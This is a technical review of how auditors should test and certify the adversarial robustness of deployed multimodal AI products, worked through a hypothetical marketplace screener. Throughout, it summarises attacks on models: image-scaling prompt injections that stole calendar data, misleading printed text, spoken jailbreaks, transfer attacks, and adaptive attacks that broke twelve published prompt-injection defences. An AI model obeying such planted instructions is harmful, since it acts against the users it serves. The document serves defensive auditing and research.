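# Evidence standards for certifying the adversarial robustness of deployed multimodal systems

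## Adversarial inputs, multimodal systems and what an auditor certifies

An adversarial input is one that someone has made or altered to cause a machine-learning system to produce a wrong or forbidden output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early instances to 1988 and, for spam filters, to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks. The change to an image can be too small for a person to notice.

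A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, such as images and text, or speech and text. Each added kind gives an attacker one more thing to alter. A buyer or regulator may ask an independent auditor for a signed answer on whether a product built on such a model withstands altered inputs. The value of that answer depends on what the auditor examined and what sort of attacker the auditor assumed.

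### One image through the system

When a user uploads a photograph to an assistant, ordinary software prepares the file before any neural network runs. *AMALIA-VL* (2026) describes an open Portuguese vision-language model for which this software cuts the image into a grid of tiles and adds a shrunken copy of the whole. Other systems resize the image. Attackers can exploit this preparation step. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reported that in several commercial products the resized image could carry instructions that were invisible to the user in the original, and that in one product this led to the theft of calendar data.

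The prepared image then goes to a vision encoder, a neural network that turns small patches of the picture into lists of numbers (vectors) that represent their content. Developers rarely build this part from scratch. AMALIA-VL uses a public encoder called SigLIP 2, and the model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from a different developer, uses the same encoder after further training. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) notes that a multimodal model inherits the weaknesses of its encoder. An attacker can therefore study a public encoder and try the resulting attacks on a closed product.

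The connector, a small network, then converts the encoder's vectors into the language model's format. In Qwen3-VL, it compresses each 2×2 block of visual features into one token, the unit in which a language model takes its input. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in the preceding model, Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors join the language model's context like the vectors of any other token. This matters for security because the architecture gives an image no lower standing than the user's words. The model therefore has to be trained to treat images as something to describe and never as something to obey, if that is how it should behave.

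Many deployed services add an output filter that blocks answers containing forbidden content. Such a filter would not catch a model calling an altered picture of a panda a dog, because "this is a dog" contains no forbidden content.

Words written on an object in plain view can be enough to attack this chain, without subtle changes to pixels. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,162 real photographs containing misleading words and found that the words significantly degrade the performance of vision-language models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of printed text that misleads a household robot, gives the SCAM result as an average accuracy drop of 26% over 99 models. *SCAM* also found that vulnerability depends on the choice of encoder and that a larger language model behind the encoder reduces the effect, so a test of the encoder alone would misjudge the product.

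Audio follows a similar route, through an audio encoder instead of a vision encoder. NIST cites an attack that slightly alters a recording so that a speech-recognition model transcribes it as any text the attacker chooses. Simpler methods also work on audio. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which speaking harmful requests aloud got them past a model's safeguards, and changing the language and accent raised the success rate further. There is much less evidence on audio than on images, however. Of the 65 studies they tabulate, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. A lack of published attacks on a voice product is therefore weak evidence that the product is robust.

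### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack has the least demanding goal, which is to produce any wrong answer. A targeted attack has to produce one particular answer. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), for example, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, as the attackers intended. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* why a targeted attack is harder when the attacker cannot look inside the model. The alteration has to convey the same false meaning to differently built systems, while an untargeted attack only has to confuse them.

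In a jailbreak, the attacker instead wants an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. That answer may be accurate, and the attacker is normally the user. Jain and colleagues observe that safety training is commonly strongest for text, which leaves images and sound as easier ways around it.

In the remaining case, the user is the victim. The attacker plants an instruction in material that the system will read, such as a web page or a photograph, and waits for a user to submit it. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. It is the most worrying of the four for systems that can act, because the damage can go beyond a bad answer. One experiment in the survey by Jain and colleagues used an altered image to make a model operate tools such as a calendar, although the user's text didn't ask it to.

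These goals need different scoring. For a wrong answer the tester needs the right answer to compare with, for forbidden content a judgement of whether the reply is harmful, and for a planted instruction a record of what the system did. A good result on one says little about the others. (Poisoning of the training data is a separate threat. It happens before deployment, and tests with altered inputs can easily miss it.)

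### The terms of a test

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows, may change and can spend | A stranger with an ordinary account wants a chosen description, may alter one image and can send 1,000 queries |
| Perturbation budget | The largest change to an input that a test allows | No pixel value moves by more than 4/255 of the brightness range |
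| Attack success rate | The share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal | 270 of 900 attacked images get a wrong answer: 30% |
| Robust accuracy | The share of test inputs that the system still answers correctly under the strongest attack tried on each | 630 of 1,000 images survive every attack: 63% |
| White-box access | Access to the system's weights and internal values | The developer's own security team attacks the model |
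| Black-box access | Access to inputs and outputs only | A customer uploads images and reads the replies |
| Static test | A test with attacks fixed in advance or made without regard to the defence | The same 1,000 altered images go to every product |
| Adaptive attack | An attack designed against the particular defence under test | The attacker knows that the service compresses uploads and plans for it |

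Papers usually write the budget as a bound on the size of the change, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where δ is the change, ε is the limit and p determines how size is measured. With p = ∞, the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker may change every pixel a little. With p = 0, it applies to the number of values changed, which is closer to a small sticker. Neither describes a word written on a mug well. Real attackers also don't necessarily respect such limits. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, without any optimisation. A budget makes tests comparable, but it can also exclude the methods real attackers use.

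An example shows how the two rates in the table differ. A system answers 900 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. One attack makes it fail on 200 of those 900 and another on 150, with 80 images falling to both. Reported separately, the attacks leave accuracies of 70% and 75%. But an attacker who can try both succeeds on 200 + 150 − 80 = 270 images, so the robust accuracy is 63%. The less the attacks overlap, the further robust accuracy falls below the separate figures. A model can also resist one type of attack and be vulnerable to another. *PHANTOM* (2026), a static test, ran one fixed set of attacks on 15 models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 appeared highly robust to the attack type that worked best on almost all the others but were particularly vulnerable to another type, a difference that an average over attack types would hide.

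An attack success rate also means very little without the threshold for success, which somebody has to choose when answers are open-ended. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses a strict threshold, a similarity score of 0.9, and reports success rates of 0.3% to 15% on closed models. The paper's own attack on Claude Opus 4.6 has a success rate of 12.1%, but the average similarity is 0.613. If scores run from 0 to 1, at least 44% of the answers must score above 0.3 to produce that average. A laboratory with a threshold of 0.3 would therefore have reported a rate more than three times as high from the same run.

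NIST treats white-box attacks as the test against a worst-case adversary and black-box attacks as more practical. An attacker's access to a closed multimodal product can fall between the two, because the product may contain a public encoder. NIST calls such cases grey-box. An attacker with no inside knowledge can still craft an altered image on open models and then use it against a closed one, which researchers call a transfer attack. Jia and colleagues attacked commercial models this way.

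For an auditor, the most important distinction is probably between a static test and an adaptive attack. NIST reports that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against relatively weak attackers, and that stronger attacks have then broken them. A static test can show that a system fails, but when the system passes, the most likely explanation may be that nobody designed an attack specifically for it.

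### Two meanings of "certify"

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines certification as attestation by a third party, meaning a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. That body decides whether the evidence shows that the product meets specified requirements and, if it does, issues a statement saying so. An outside consultant whom the developer controls does not qualify, because ISO/IEC counts the consultant's work as the developer's own. The statement is not in itself a legal guarantee, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it.

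Machine-learning papers use "certified" differently. In them, "certified robustness" means a proof that, for a given image x and a given budget ε, the system's output F satisfies F(x + δ) = F(x) for every change δ no larger than ε. The proof requires no signed statement or independent body. It does not extend to other images, larger changes, or parts of the system it leaves out, such as a resizing step.

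A developer can truthfully call a model "certified robust" based on proofs about a set of test images, but a buyer may reasonably think this means that an outside body has approved the product. It is safer to keep "certificate" for the auditor's signed conclusion and to call the proof a mathematical guarantee. An auditor may use such guarantees as evidence, but may also sign a certificate without any, provided that the tests support everything stated in it.

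### Tests and audits

ISO/IEC defines testing as determining an object's characteristics according to a procedure. For example, a tester might add noise of a stated severity to 1,000 pictures and count how many an image classifier labels correctly. An auditor treats that count as one piece of evidence and judges whether it is enough to support a robustness claim. Such a claim is a statement that a named system keeps a stated behaviour under stated attacks, to a stated level. ISO/IEC adds that the audit requirements must exist before the audit begins. Otherwise the auditor could fit them to the results.

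In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for AI and say that an audit must also state the scope and limits of its judgement. An audit can reject a claim even if the test was run competently and the count is right. For example, the claim may concern deliberate attacks when the test used random noise, or the test may have covered the bare model when customers get a model with preprocessing and a filter around it. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for such audits from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and 81% of the ratings were favourable. That is decent evidence of agreement about what an audit should contain, but nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits, so it is unknown whether audits built this way catch more failures.

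Ordinary accuracy testing cannot establish adversarial robustness, however large the test set. It estimates how often the system is right on the kinds of input that users normally send. A claim of adversarial robustness is about the worst input within the attacker's reach, and an average carries almost no information about that. A colour image of 384 by 384 pixels, for example, has 442,368 values. If each may move by up to 4 steps out of 255 in either direction, it has 9 possible settings, and the number of permitted variants of the image has more than 420,000 digits. The harmful variants may be so rare that random sampling would never find one. A system could therefore score 99% on millions of ordinary photographs even if every one of them had a harmful variant within those limits. An attacker searches for these variants using whatever information the system reveals, so the tester has to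 search as well. Finding one refutes a claim that none exists, but a failed search shows only that this search, with this much effort, found nothing.

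## Stating the claim, fixing the system and getting access

No test could settle a developer's claim that "the model is robust to adversarial images", because the claim doesn't specify which model is meant, who alters the images and by how much, or what counts as a failure. Owotogbe and colleagues advise auditors to define the claim before choosing tests. In their scheme, the scope of an audit includes the system's boundary, the disturbances and failures in question, the setting in which people use the system, the assumptions, and a justification for anything left out. For adversarial inputs, the developer also has to describe the attacker.

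### From a slogan to a checkable claim

A hypothetical product, ListingCheck, illustrates the rewriting. An online marketplace uses it to screen goods. When a seller uploads a photograph and a title, the system labels the listing "allowed" or "prohibited" or passes it to a human reviewer.

The developer first replaces "the model" with a specific system and version, ListingCheck 4.2 as it runs in the marketplace's app on 1 October 2026. The system includes the resizing step, the model, the operator's standing instructions to the model, the output filter and the score above which a listing goes to a human.

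The next step is to specify which input types the attacker controls. The slogan mentions only images, but sellers write their own titles, and a misleading title might help an altered photograph get through. Every attacker can write such a title, so the claim lets the attacker choose both the image and the title.

The attacker wants a prohibited item, such as a banned knife, to be labelled "allowed". The developer would need a separate claim to cover an attacker who wants a competitor's harmless goods blocked.

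The developer then has to specify what the attacker knows and can do. The seller has an ordinary account and knows that the service resizes and compresses photographs, but doesn't have the model's weights. The seller may change each pixel value by up to 4/255 or add printed words and objects to the scene, as long as a person can still recognise the item. A pixel limit alone would have excluded a note taped to the knife, which is probably the easiest attack. The seller is also limited to 1,000 uploads per item. Without a limit on uploads, a success rate means little, because a persistent seller could keep trying until something got through.

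The claim defines "robust" as a required behaviour with a threshold. The system should label a prohibited item "prohibited" or send it to a human. The attacker succeeds on an item if any one of 1,000 uploads is labelled "allowed", and may succeed on at most 2% of items. But a system that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of 0%, so the claim also needs a threshold for ordinary listings. Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to check for this kind of trade-off, where greater robustness reduces accuracy or worsens some other property.

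That leaves the exclusions. The developer leaves out video because the app doesn't accept it, and stolen weights and tampering with training data because the company handles those risks through other controls. An auditor should be suspicious of any exclusion that removes an easy attack without a reason of this sort. The finished claim reads:

> The configuration of ListingCheck 4.2 running in the marketplace's app on 1 October 2026 labels listings for prohibited items "prohibited" or sends them to a human reviewer. A seller who has an ordinary account and knows how the service prepares photographs, but does not have the model's weights, can get the label "allowed" for at most 2% of such items, given 1,000 uploads per item. The seller may word the title freely, and may change each pixel value by up to 4/255 or place printed words or objects in the scene, as long as a person can still recognise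 the item. The system blocks or sends to review at most 3% of unaltered listings for permitted goods. The claim does not cover video, stolen weights or tampering with training data.

An auditor can prove this claim wrong. If the auditor attacks 500 prohibited items and gets 40 of them labelled "allowed", the rate is 8% and the claim fails. Under the original wording, the developer could have replied that it didn't mean those images.

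The developer will usually propose the numbers, but it shouldn't make the final decision on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, argues that auditors must be free to choose metrics and criteria for success. It also recommends that auditors register these before any results come in, so that nobody can change the threshold afterwards.

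The requirements from Owotogbe and colleagues make a useful checklist, but the evidence behind them is weaker than one would expect from the headline figures. The team kept 74 studies from 2,890 records. The search terms required words such as "practitioner" and "interview", and the team acknowledges that this may have left technical robustness research underrepresented. This is a real weakness for anyone applying the checklist to adversarial attacks.

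The survey has problems too. The team invited 1,720 people and only 143 replied. Of the 128 whose answers it used, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and about four in five had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness. Their 5,504 ratings were mostly favourable, but it is easy to agree that audits should be independent and well documented. Two respondents pointed out that the list ignored components from outside suppliers, so the team added a 44th requirement to cover them, which nobody has rated. Deloitte, which sells audits, part-funded the work but, according to the paper, had no role in the design or analysis. No one has tried the requirements in a real audit, so it is unknown whether two auditors following them would reach the same verdict on the same product.

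### The system that customers use

A developer may offer test results for the bare model instead of the product. For ListingCheck, that would mean feeding pictures straight into the model at the size it expects, with no resizing, filter or human reviewer. The results could make the product look weaker or stronger than it is. Resizing may remove a subtle alteration that worked on the bare model. It may also create a weakness that the bare model doesn't have. The attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated on commercial products relied on the resizing step, so a test of the model alone could not have found it. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model has worrying abilities, and that a model that refuses harmful requests in a plain chat may still cause harm once a company connects it to other tools.

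A system's settings can also change while the model's weights stay the same, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". An operator might relax a filter's threshold, swap in another safety classifier, or route some users to a different model at certain times of day. An auditor's findings from a test copy would then be accurate only for a system that customers no longer use. A related mistake is to examine the company's best-behaved product and treat it as typical of the rest.

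Owotogbe et al. and Brundage et al. argue from how such systems work that the bare model and the deployed system can give different results. The argument is convincing, and the resizing attack shows that the problem is real, but neither paper measured how often it occurs. Its frequency is unknown, so an auditor has no correction factor for turning a bare-model score into a product score and has to test the product.

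Results for an open model of similar design are weaker evidence still. An attack that succeeds on the open model is worth trying on the product, but a failed attack is almost no evidence about the product, because the two models have different weights and training, even if they share an encoder. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, accepts that open models can help outsiders repeat a developer's tests. But it says this requires a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which is often hard to achieve. A model of similar design does not meet the first requirement.

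It is still useful to test the bare model as well. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to switch safety classifiers on and off, even in the least demanding kind of audit they propose. If attackers succeeded on 60% of items against ListingCheck's bare model and 2% against the whole system, the auditor would know that the surrounding parts protected nearly all the items on which the model alone failed, and where to aim the next attack. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that adversarial testing may call for a model with representative safeguards, and that a version with limited safety training may help with other assessments.

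Many products run on a model that another company supplies. For these cases, Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement after their survey that the auditor should identify outside models, data and services, assess how a failure or change in them could affect the product, and state how any lack of access limits the conclusion. A bill of materials, a list of the software, models and datasets inside a product, makes this easier. Brundage and colleagues go further, saying that an audit of such a product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model underneath. That seems too strict for a narrow claim like the one about ListingCheck, because an auditor can measure how the whole product responds to altered photographs without knowing how the supplier trained the model. The harder problem is that the supplier may replace the model next month, so the claim also has to name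 the supplier's version, and a change would call for new tests.

The auditor also needs proof that the system under test is the one in production. Brundage and colleagues propose comparing the audited and deployed models using statistical signatures of their behaviour. A simpler check is to repeat part of the test through ordinary customer accounts that the developer doesn't know about and compare the results.

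### What each kind of access can support

Following earlier work on AI audits, Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access: black-box, white-box and "outside-the-box". Outside-the-box access means information about how the company built, tested and deployed the system. An auditor may have any combination of the three.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Claims it can support | What stays open |
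|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Claims about attackers with a customer's access, up to the effort that the auditor spent | Attackers with inside knowledge; whether the hidden parts match the developer's description |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal values as well | Claims about attackers who know the model in full, if the auditor also has the surrounding software | Resizing, filters and routing, if the developer hands over only the model |
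| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, data, logs and internal test results | Claims about what the system contains, which version runs and how the developer tested it | How the system behaves under attack |

White-box access may not be enough for an auditor to test the product, because even a full set of model weights doesn't include the code that resizes a photograph or the rule that sends a listing to a human.

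At a minimum, the auditor should have everything the claim grants the attacker. The seller in the ListingCheck claim knows how the service prepares photographs, so the auditor needs that information and a way to upload pictures. The seller doesn't have the weights, so the auditor can test the claim without them, although white-box attacks usually find more failures. If the product ran on customers' phones, where a determined attacker might extract the weights, the developer could not support the corresponding claim with black-box results.

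Black-box access also has to allow enough uploads for the audit. Attacking 500 items with 1,000 uploads each takes up to 500,000 uploads, and an ordinary account would probably hit a limit long before that. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask for permissive rate limits as part of the minimum access. If the upload limit is one of the product's defences, the auditor can lift it to save time and still count each simulated seller's attempts against the budget.

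Auditors can use documents and internal results to learn which defence to attack and to detect selective reporting. A developer might have run twelve kinds of attack and submitted only the eight that failed to break the system. Querying the system would not reveal this, but internal records might. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors check the company's own tests by re-running a sample of them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that documentation describes the intended design, which may differ from what operates in practice, so documents can't replace an attack.

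### When the developer refuses access

Developers have some good reasons to limit what auditors can see. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Privacy law restricts who may see some datasets, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from some information. An auditor who works for several competitors might carry knowledge from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum adds that repeating a developer's tests takes time and computing power, and that detailed documents about safeguards could help people defeat them. This last concern is especially strong in a robustness audit, because an attacker would most like to have the filter's code and the list of known weaknesses.

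The two reports draw different conclusions from these risks. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers should give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect weights and training data, though it acknowledges that independent testing usually needs more hands-on access than a review of the developer's own work. It also expects assessors to prove that they can protect confidential information before they receive it. Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to satisfy a sceptical outsider, and would manage the risks by requiring work on the company's premises, monitored laptops, or a small team under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also mention software that lets both sides keep their information confidential during a test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but so far only on small systems that were not in production.

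Auditors should also be able to keep their tests secret from the developer. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can't monitor, and a commitment from the developer not to keep the auditor's test inputs or train on them. In a robustness audit, a developer who saw the altered pictures could block those particular pictures without fixing the weakness they exposed.

On balance, a developer can fairly insist on conditions, and can fairly refuse material that the claim doesn't depend on. A flat refusal of material that the claim does depend on is much harder to defend when those conditions are available. The auditor's wording should reflect the difference. Owotogbe and colleagues say that the parties should record what the auditor may and may not inspect, for how long, and how each restriction limits the conclusion. Where the law or confidentiality blocks one source,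 they should name any permitted substitute. Brundage and colleagues want the final report to list exclusions with the reason for each, including denial of access. For ListingCheck, the auditor might write:

> The developer declined to provide the model's weights or the source code of the output filter, citing the risk of theft. The auditor tested the production system through customer accounts with upload limits lifted, and had the developer's description of how the service prepares photographs. The conclusion applies to sellers with that access and knowledge, but not to anyone who has obtained the weights or the filter's code.

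This refusal narrows the conclusion but does not invalidate it, because the claim never covered attackers with the weights. If the developer instead refused to confirm which version runs in production, the auditor could not say which version the certificate covered and should not issue it. When a company does not adequately justify withholding evidence, Brundage and colleagues recommend an adverse inference, meaning that the auditor counts the missing evidence against the company. They cite financial audit standards as precedent and want an arbitrator for disputes. Without such a rule, a developer with something to hide would do better by refusing than by cooperating.

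### Independence and levels of assurance

Owotogbe and colleagues ask the auditor to disclose who selected and paid for the audit, whether the auditor ever helped build or run the system, and any other tie that could bias the verdict. They note that an internal auditor may know the system better, while an external auditor is more independent of it. Independent review had less support in their survey than most of the other requirements, with 76% of respondents in favour and 20% neutral.

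Brundage and colleagues are stricter and do not count a company's internal audit department as independent. The lead auditor should own no shares directly in the company, the audit firm should not depend on any one client for a large part of its revenue, and payment must not depend on the result. They consider even these rules insufficient, because an auditor who hopes for more work has a motive to please the client. They want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment arrangements that avoid direct dependence on the company under audit.

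The Frontier Model Forum defines independence mainly by method. Assessors should use tests they have chosen themselves, but for open-ended assessments they may be company employees if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that run the company's own assessments. The Forum's list of key elements for a good assessment has no rules on shareholdings or payment, and it leaves the timing and depth of assessments largely to developers. The report deals with tests for extreme risks such as biological weapons, though, and expressly leaves broader auditing aside. Both sides also have interests at stake, since the Forum's members would face the audits and *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, which carry out such assessments.

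A certificate should come from a body independent of the provider, as ISO/IEC's definition already requires. The provider's employees don't meet that requirement, but skilled employees can still find serious failures, and an auditor should want to see their results.

The two reports also differ on how to express confidence in a result. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, and the auditor would state the level in the report:

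| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial inside access, internal documents, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
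| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

They call the costs very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable, level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

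The Frontier Model Forum has no such scale and sorts assessments by purpose. In "confirmation", outsiders check or repeat the developer's own tests. In "robustness", they apply different methods, including adversarial testing. Robustness here means how well the evidence for a safety claim holds up, not specifically resistance to altered inputs. In "supplementation", they provide the developer with expertise or extra help. These labels describe what the outsiders did but not how far a reader can rely on the result. Confirmation alone would be a poor basis for a robustness certificate, since repeating a weak attack gives the same reassuring result. The Forum itself says supplementation is less about evaluating claims.

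Neither scheme fits ListingCheck exactly. The four levels are meant for whole frontier AI companies, and the marketplace's auditor doesn't need to interview staff about governance or account for the company's computing power. But level 1 has a serious gap here, because the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. The check that the audited model is the deployed one appears only at level 2. An auditor of a single product could include that check, add access to the preprocessing code and internal test results, and leave out the company-wide work. That should cost less than a full level 2 audit, although no one has published a figure.

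## Attack tests an auditor should accept

Once the auditor of ListingCheck has settled the claim, the version and the access, they decide which attacks count as evidence. It makes sense to run the attacks that take the least work first, because a clear failure ends the audit early. The order is a fixed set of attacks, the strongest standard methods, attacks transferred from other models, attacks designed against the product itself and, last, attacks by skilled people.

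### Fixed and standard attacks

An auditor can use a static test as a screen. If a public collection of altered photographs gets 8% of prohibited items past ListingCheck, the auditor can skip the expensive stages. If nothing gets through, the auditor knows only that the product resists those pictures, and the developer may have trained on them. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) describes how mature defences neutralise fixed image templates with text-reading filters, layout detectors and keyword scanners. A fixed attack cannot adapt to these defences, so *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) rejects static tests as support for any claim about attackers who know the defence or can keep trying.

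A fixed attack can succeed far less often than one that adapts to the model's responses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds on GPT-5 Mini, a language model, with no added defence. The fixed attack had a success rate of 0%, compared with 75% for an automated search that used the model's responses to improve its attempts.

The second stage uses strong general-purpose attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a formula for what the tester would ideally measure:

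average over (x, y) of max L(F(x + δ), y), for all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here y is the right answer for image x, and L measures how wrong the system's output is. For each image, the formula takes the largest L that any permitted change could cause. Nobody can compute that maximum for a large model, so the tester uses the worst change that an attack finds. Measured robustness is therefore an upper limit on true robustness, and a poor attack makes the product look more robust.

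Most strong attacks on images use gradients. A gradient shows how the model's error would change if each pixel value moved slightly, and the attack uses this to increase the error step by step within the perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is universally strongest and that running several near-copies of the same one adds little. Testers therefore often use a varied package of attacks, such as the one in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). "Parameter-free" means that the tester has no settings to choose, so a poor choice can't weaken the test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) works out how to divide a fixed number of model queries among a pool of attacks to estimate how robustness falls as the perturbation budget grows.

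A pass at this stage shows that well-known methods, at the stated effort, do not break the model. It's real evidence, but it depends on the effort. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) tested defences for CLIP, a widely used image-and-text encoder, with a long 100-step attack and found that a defence published only a year earlier gave limited robustness. (The paper proposes a rival defence, so its authors had a reason to look hard.)

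Gradient attacks also need the model's weights. Without the weights, ListingCheck's auditor can run attacks that use only the model's outputs, but Carlini and colleagues note that these often take more than 100,000 queries, and the claim allows a seller only 1,000 uploads per item. The model may therefore pass because the attack ran out of queries rather than because the model is robust.

### Attacks transferred from other models

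A seller with 1,000 uploads would do better to prepare the photograph on public models before trying it on ListingCheck. This is why transferred attacks need their own stage, and why a good result with them is easy to overrate.

Jia and colleagues compared transfer attacks on the same 1,000 pairs of images. On GPT-5.6-Luna, the stronger of the two earlier attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time and their new one 55.7%, so an auditor using the older attack would have reported less than half the new attack's success rate. On Claude Opus 5 the improvement was only 7.3 percentage points, so auditors cannot apply a standard correction to results from a slightly outdated attack.

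Transferred attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the product's robustness. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) describes an adaptive image attack that reached about 95% of its maximum possible success on the model it was built for but lost its effectiveness on others. The paper attributes this to differences in design between the models. A product may therefore resist that attack simply because it differs from the model the attack was built for.

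Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend using a practice model as close as possible to the target, ideally the same model without its defence, and preparing images that fool several practice models at once. For ListingCheck, that would mean using the supplier's base model if it is public, or else several models that share its encoder. A pass then shows that a seller who prepares images on those models would probably fail, but it doesn't cover a seller who finds a closer match to ListingCheck.

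### Attacks designed against the product

An adaptive tester uses the design of the defence to work out what would defeat it. Carlini and colleagues consider this the most important part of any evaluation and think tests without it have very limited value. They also reject the still common assumption that attackers won't know about the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) assumes that real attackers have the public model but don't know about the defence, so it attacks the bare CLIP encoder and then feeds the resulting images to the defended system. That may describe some attackers, but an auditor should classify the result as a transfer attack result.

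An attacker's knowledge can matter more than their computing power. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports an attack on a layered defence for systems that look up documents before they answer. The attacker defeated one layer by leaving out a single string, without running any optimisation or querying a model. Anyone who had read the specification could have done this.

An auditor should not accept an attack test merely because the developer calls it adaptive. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive tests, yet the new attacks got past all thirteen defences and reduced their accuracy substantially below what was claimed. Most of the defences turned out to add no robustness. The new attacks required no new technical tools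 and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The original tests often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one, or left out part of the defence. A tester should attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which reviews a decade of broken image defences, lists adversarial training as an exception that still holds up in tests. In this method, the developer trains the model on attacks recomputed against it as it learns. The protection doesn't extend to other threat models, and the method reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *ATAC* (2025) also reports that a CLIP defence keeps some robustness under adaptive attack, but the defence's developers ran those tests themselves.

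For ListingCheck, the adaptive tester would study how the service resizes and compresses photographs, look for alterations that survive both steps, and vary the title to match. Testers have tools for handling steps that involve randomness or block gradients, so neither is a reason to skip this stage. A pass shows that testers who knew the design found no successful attack in a stated amount of time.

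### Twelve defences that had reported near-zero success

The best recent evidence on how much these stages matter comes from Nasr and colleagues, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences for language models, tailoring their attacks to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The team used four families of attack. The first follows gradients. The second uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking language model on the score each attempt receives. The third is a search that keeps the most promising attempts and varies them, and the fourth relies on human attackers. The team chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence, rather than running all four on every one.

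| Defence | Approach | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | 95% or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction against harmful requests | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
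| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions inside data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Similar training, for a model that uses tools | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 94% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input makes a model forget a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
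| MELON | Runs the task a second time with a different request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Static tests had given much lower attack success rates. MetaSecAlign had reported 2% on a fixed benchmark, and fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as rarely as 1% of the time. Knowledge of the defense also helped the attacker, as success against MELON rose from 76% to 95% once the attacking model had the paper and the implementation.

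The 2020 claim by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks now looks a little too strong. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the methodology section of each defence's paper and let it work out an approach. But people still had to design a way of scoring attempts for each defence.

With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, the search succeeded in only 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence. The team believe that a larger budget would break this model too, but they haven't shown it. They also left out designs in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would be bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Those designs suit fewer tasks. The study shows that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is almost worthless as evidence about an attacker who adapts,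 but it doesn't show that every possible defence fails.

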